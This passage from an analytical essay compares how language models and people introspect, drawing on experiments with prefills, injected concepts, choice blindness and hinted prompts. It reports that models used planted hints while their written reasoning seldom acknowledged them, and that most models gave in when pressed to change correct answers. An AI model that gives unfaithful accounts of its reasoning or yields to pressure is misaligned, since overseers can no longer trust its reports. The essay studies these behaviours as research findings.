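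Shiller accepts that developers could probably train models to introspect. An experiment similar to the study of rental homes provides some evidence for this. As Lindsey describes it, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using random weights for the features of each option. The models could then report those weights accurately without seeing their choices, and further training improved the reports. But the models may have used a description of the assistant, as in the Spider-Man example. They were also reporting a general policy, not how they had reached one particular answer.

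Training can change so much that failures in current models are weak evidence about future ones. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports null results for open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, but warns that larger size or different training could change the outcome.

### Has anything shaped people to explain themselves?

In the discussion of Shiller's essay, one commenter argues that people evolved to be good at introspection because they survive by teaching each other skills. Suppose a youngster watching an elder chip flint asks why the last blow was higher up. Even a vague answer, such as that the lump was bigger, teaches more than "I have no idea". Shiller is not convinced and thinks human introspection may partly be a by-product of other traits.

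The flint example supports a weaker conclusion than the commenter draws from it. The youngster benefits from hearing about a method that works, whether or not the elder used it to decide where to strike. Similarly, a teacher who explains how to carry digits in addition is useful even if the teacher adds in some other way. Teaching therefore rewards useful explanations, which only sometimes describe the speaker's own thinking accurately.

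People probably still have some advantage here. They have spent years explaining their own decisions to others who know them and can object, whereas a model mostly learns from explanations of decisions that someone else made. But this advantage comes from experience, and developers could give models more experience of that kind.

### Do both explain themselves as an observer would?

A third view is that models and people are in much the same position, because both mostly interpret their own behavior as an outsider would. Nisbett and Wilson said this about people, and Zakharova makes a similar point about models that judge their sampling temperature from their own writing.

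*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a prompt. The models used the hints, but their written reasoning acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. People do something similar, according to the book. It also describes a study in which Song, Hu and Mahowald asked models whether sentences were grammatically acceptable. A model's judgments matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned.

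Some of a model's apparent self-knowledge may come from similarity. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues found that a model predicts another model's output better the more alike the two are, and that being the same model gives no further advantage. In the same way, a woman might predict her twin's choices well without access to her twin's mind.

Lederman and Mahowald tested two models that sometimes detected an injection without identifying it, and "apple" was the most common wrong guess in both. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, because the models combined a real ability to detect anomalies with an invented account of their content. The comparison fits the invented account better than the detection, since the shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right never reported that anything seemed unusual. Even the invented accounts differ, because the shoppers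 gave plausible causes of their choice, whereas "apple" seems to be a default word. Lederman and Mahowald also say that their experiments cover only injections, and that other kinds of self-knowledge may work differently.

People and models do not rely only on observing their own behavior. People who chose between rental homes described their own priorities better than observers who had seen all their choices. When researchers replaced entries in Llama's cache but left the text alone, Llama changed its verdict on whether its answer had been prefilled. An observer with only the transcript could not have noticed the replacement. But both plausibly rely on observation whenever the real cause left nothing they can report. Song and colleagues' definition of introspection suggests testing both by whether they do better than an outsider with equal resources. People sometimes pass this test, and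 *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the results for language models mixed.

### Swapped photographs and prefilled words

Choice blindness looks like the human version of a prefill, since in both cases a researcher secretly replaces the outcome of a choice and then asks about it. But people missed most of the swapped photographs, while Claude models typically disowned the prefilled word "bread".

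Much of this difference comes from the tasks. "Bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting, but a rejected face is still a reasonable choice. When Lindsey got a model to accept "bread", he had changed its earlier state to match the word, so there was less of a mismatch to notice. The experimenters who used photographs changed only the outcome. To copy Lindsey's experiment with people, they would also have had to plant a preference for the other face.

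Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested people and models on more similar material. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. Four times each, they were then shown the reply they had rejected, told it was their choice and asked to justify it. They reported only 9% of these swaps. Some of their justifications still fitted the reply they had actually picked, as some had with the photographs.

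Wu then had fifteen language models choose between replies and told each one, for example, "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had picked B. Nine of them accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Models accepted it more often when their original preference had been weak.

This doesn't show that the models had better access to their earlier decisions than the people did. Each model still had its first answer in the conversation, while the people could no longer see what they had picked. Wu repeated the test with models that had written only the label of their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, although Wu's abstract makes the increase sound general. Six models still caught nearly every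 false statement, but they could have done so by reading the label or judging the two replies again, and neither requires access to the original decision.

A model can also abandon an answer it has in view. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change its mind, the median model among the thirteen with a clean test gave in 91.4% of the time.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* found that forgetting alone doesn't produce the effect in people. A person can remember the original choice and still fail to compare it with the outcome. A model with a perfect record could fail in the same way if no later pass makes the comparison.

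People and models are most alike in what they don't report. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from people's pupils and behavior that they detect some swaps they don't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference after a prefill without identifying the inserted text as foreign. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. But a model may return to its usual answer just because it reconsiders the question, without having detected the insertion.

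Studies cited in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* report that a false outcome can also change people's later preferences and distort their memories. A prefill can influence everything a model writes afterwards, but it can't change the cache entries for the text before it.

### What outsiders can inspect

A model's thinking is more open to inspection than a person's for a developer who has the weights and the full text. The developer can run the same conversation a thousand times, or change one stored value to see what happens. Researchers can't rerun a shopper's choice of stockings in this way, because they can't restore the shopper's earlier state of mind.

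But this is an advantage for the developer, and the model can't use either method when a user asks it "why?". By Song and colleagues' definition, easy inspection even makes privileged access harder to achieve, because it helps the outsider whom the model has to outperform.

Inspection could still help models indirectly. Lindsey expects that if models become able to introspect, interpretability research may turn toward building "lie detectors" that check their reports. The same checks could provide explanations that researchers know to be true of the network. Training has mostly lacked such explanations, though Li, Guo and colleagues used similar ones to train their explainers.

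The comparison below covers only what the model or the person can use without such help.

| Question | Model | Person | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good is the record? | Detailed and unchanging while the text survives, but without the probabilities, attention weights or random draw | Sparse and fading, and later events can distort it | The model, unless a system has deleted the relevant text |
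| How much of it can the explainer reach? | All the surviving text, but stored results only in higher layers and often not in a sayable form | Most of what they paid attention to, until they forget it, but not the steps of automatic processes | Depends on the step |
| Has anything shaped the explainer to use it? | Very little so far, beyond imitating people's explanations | Years of explaining their own decisions, though others often reward a useful explanation whether or not it is accurate | Probably the person, but training could change this |
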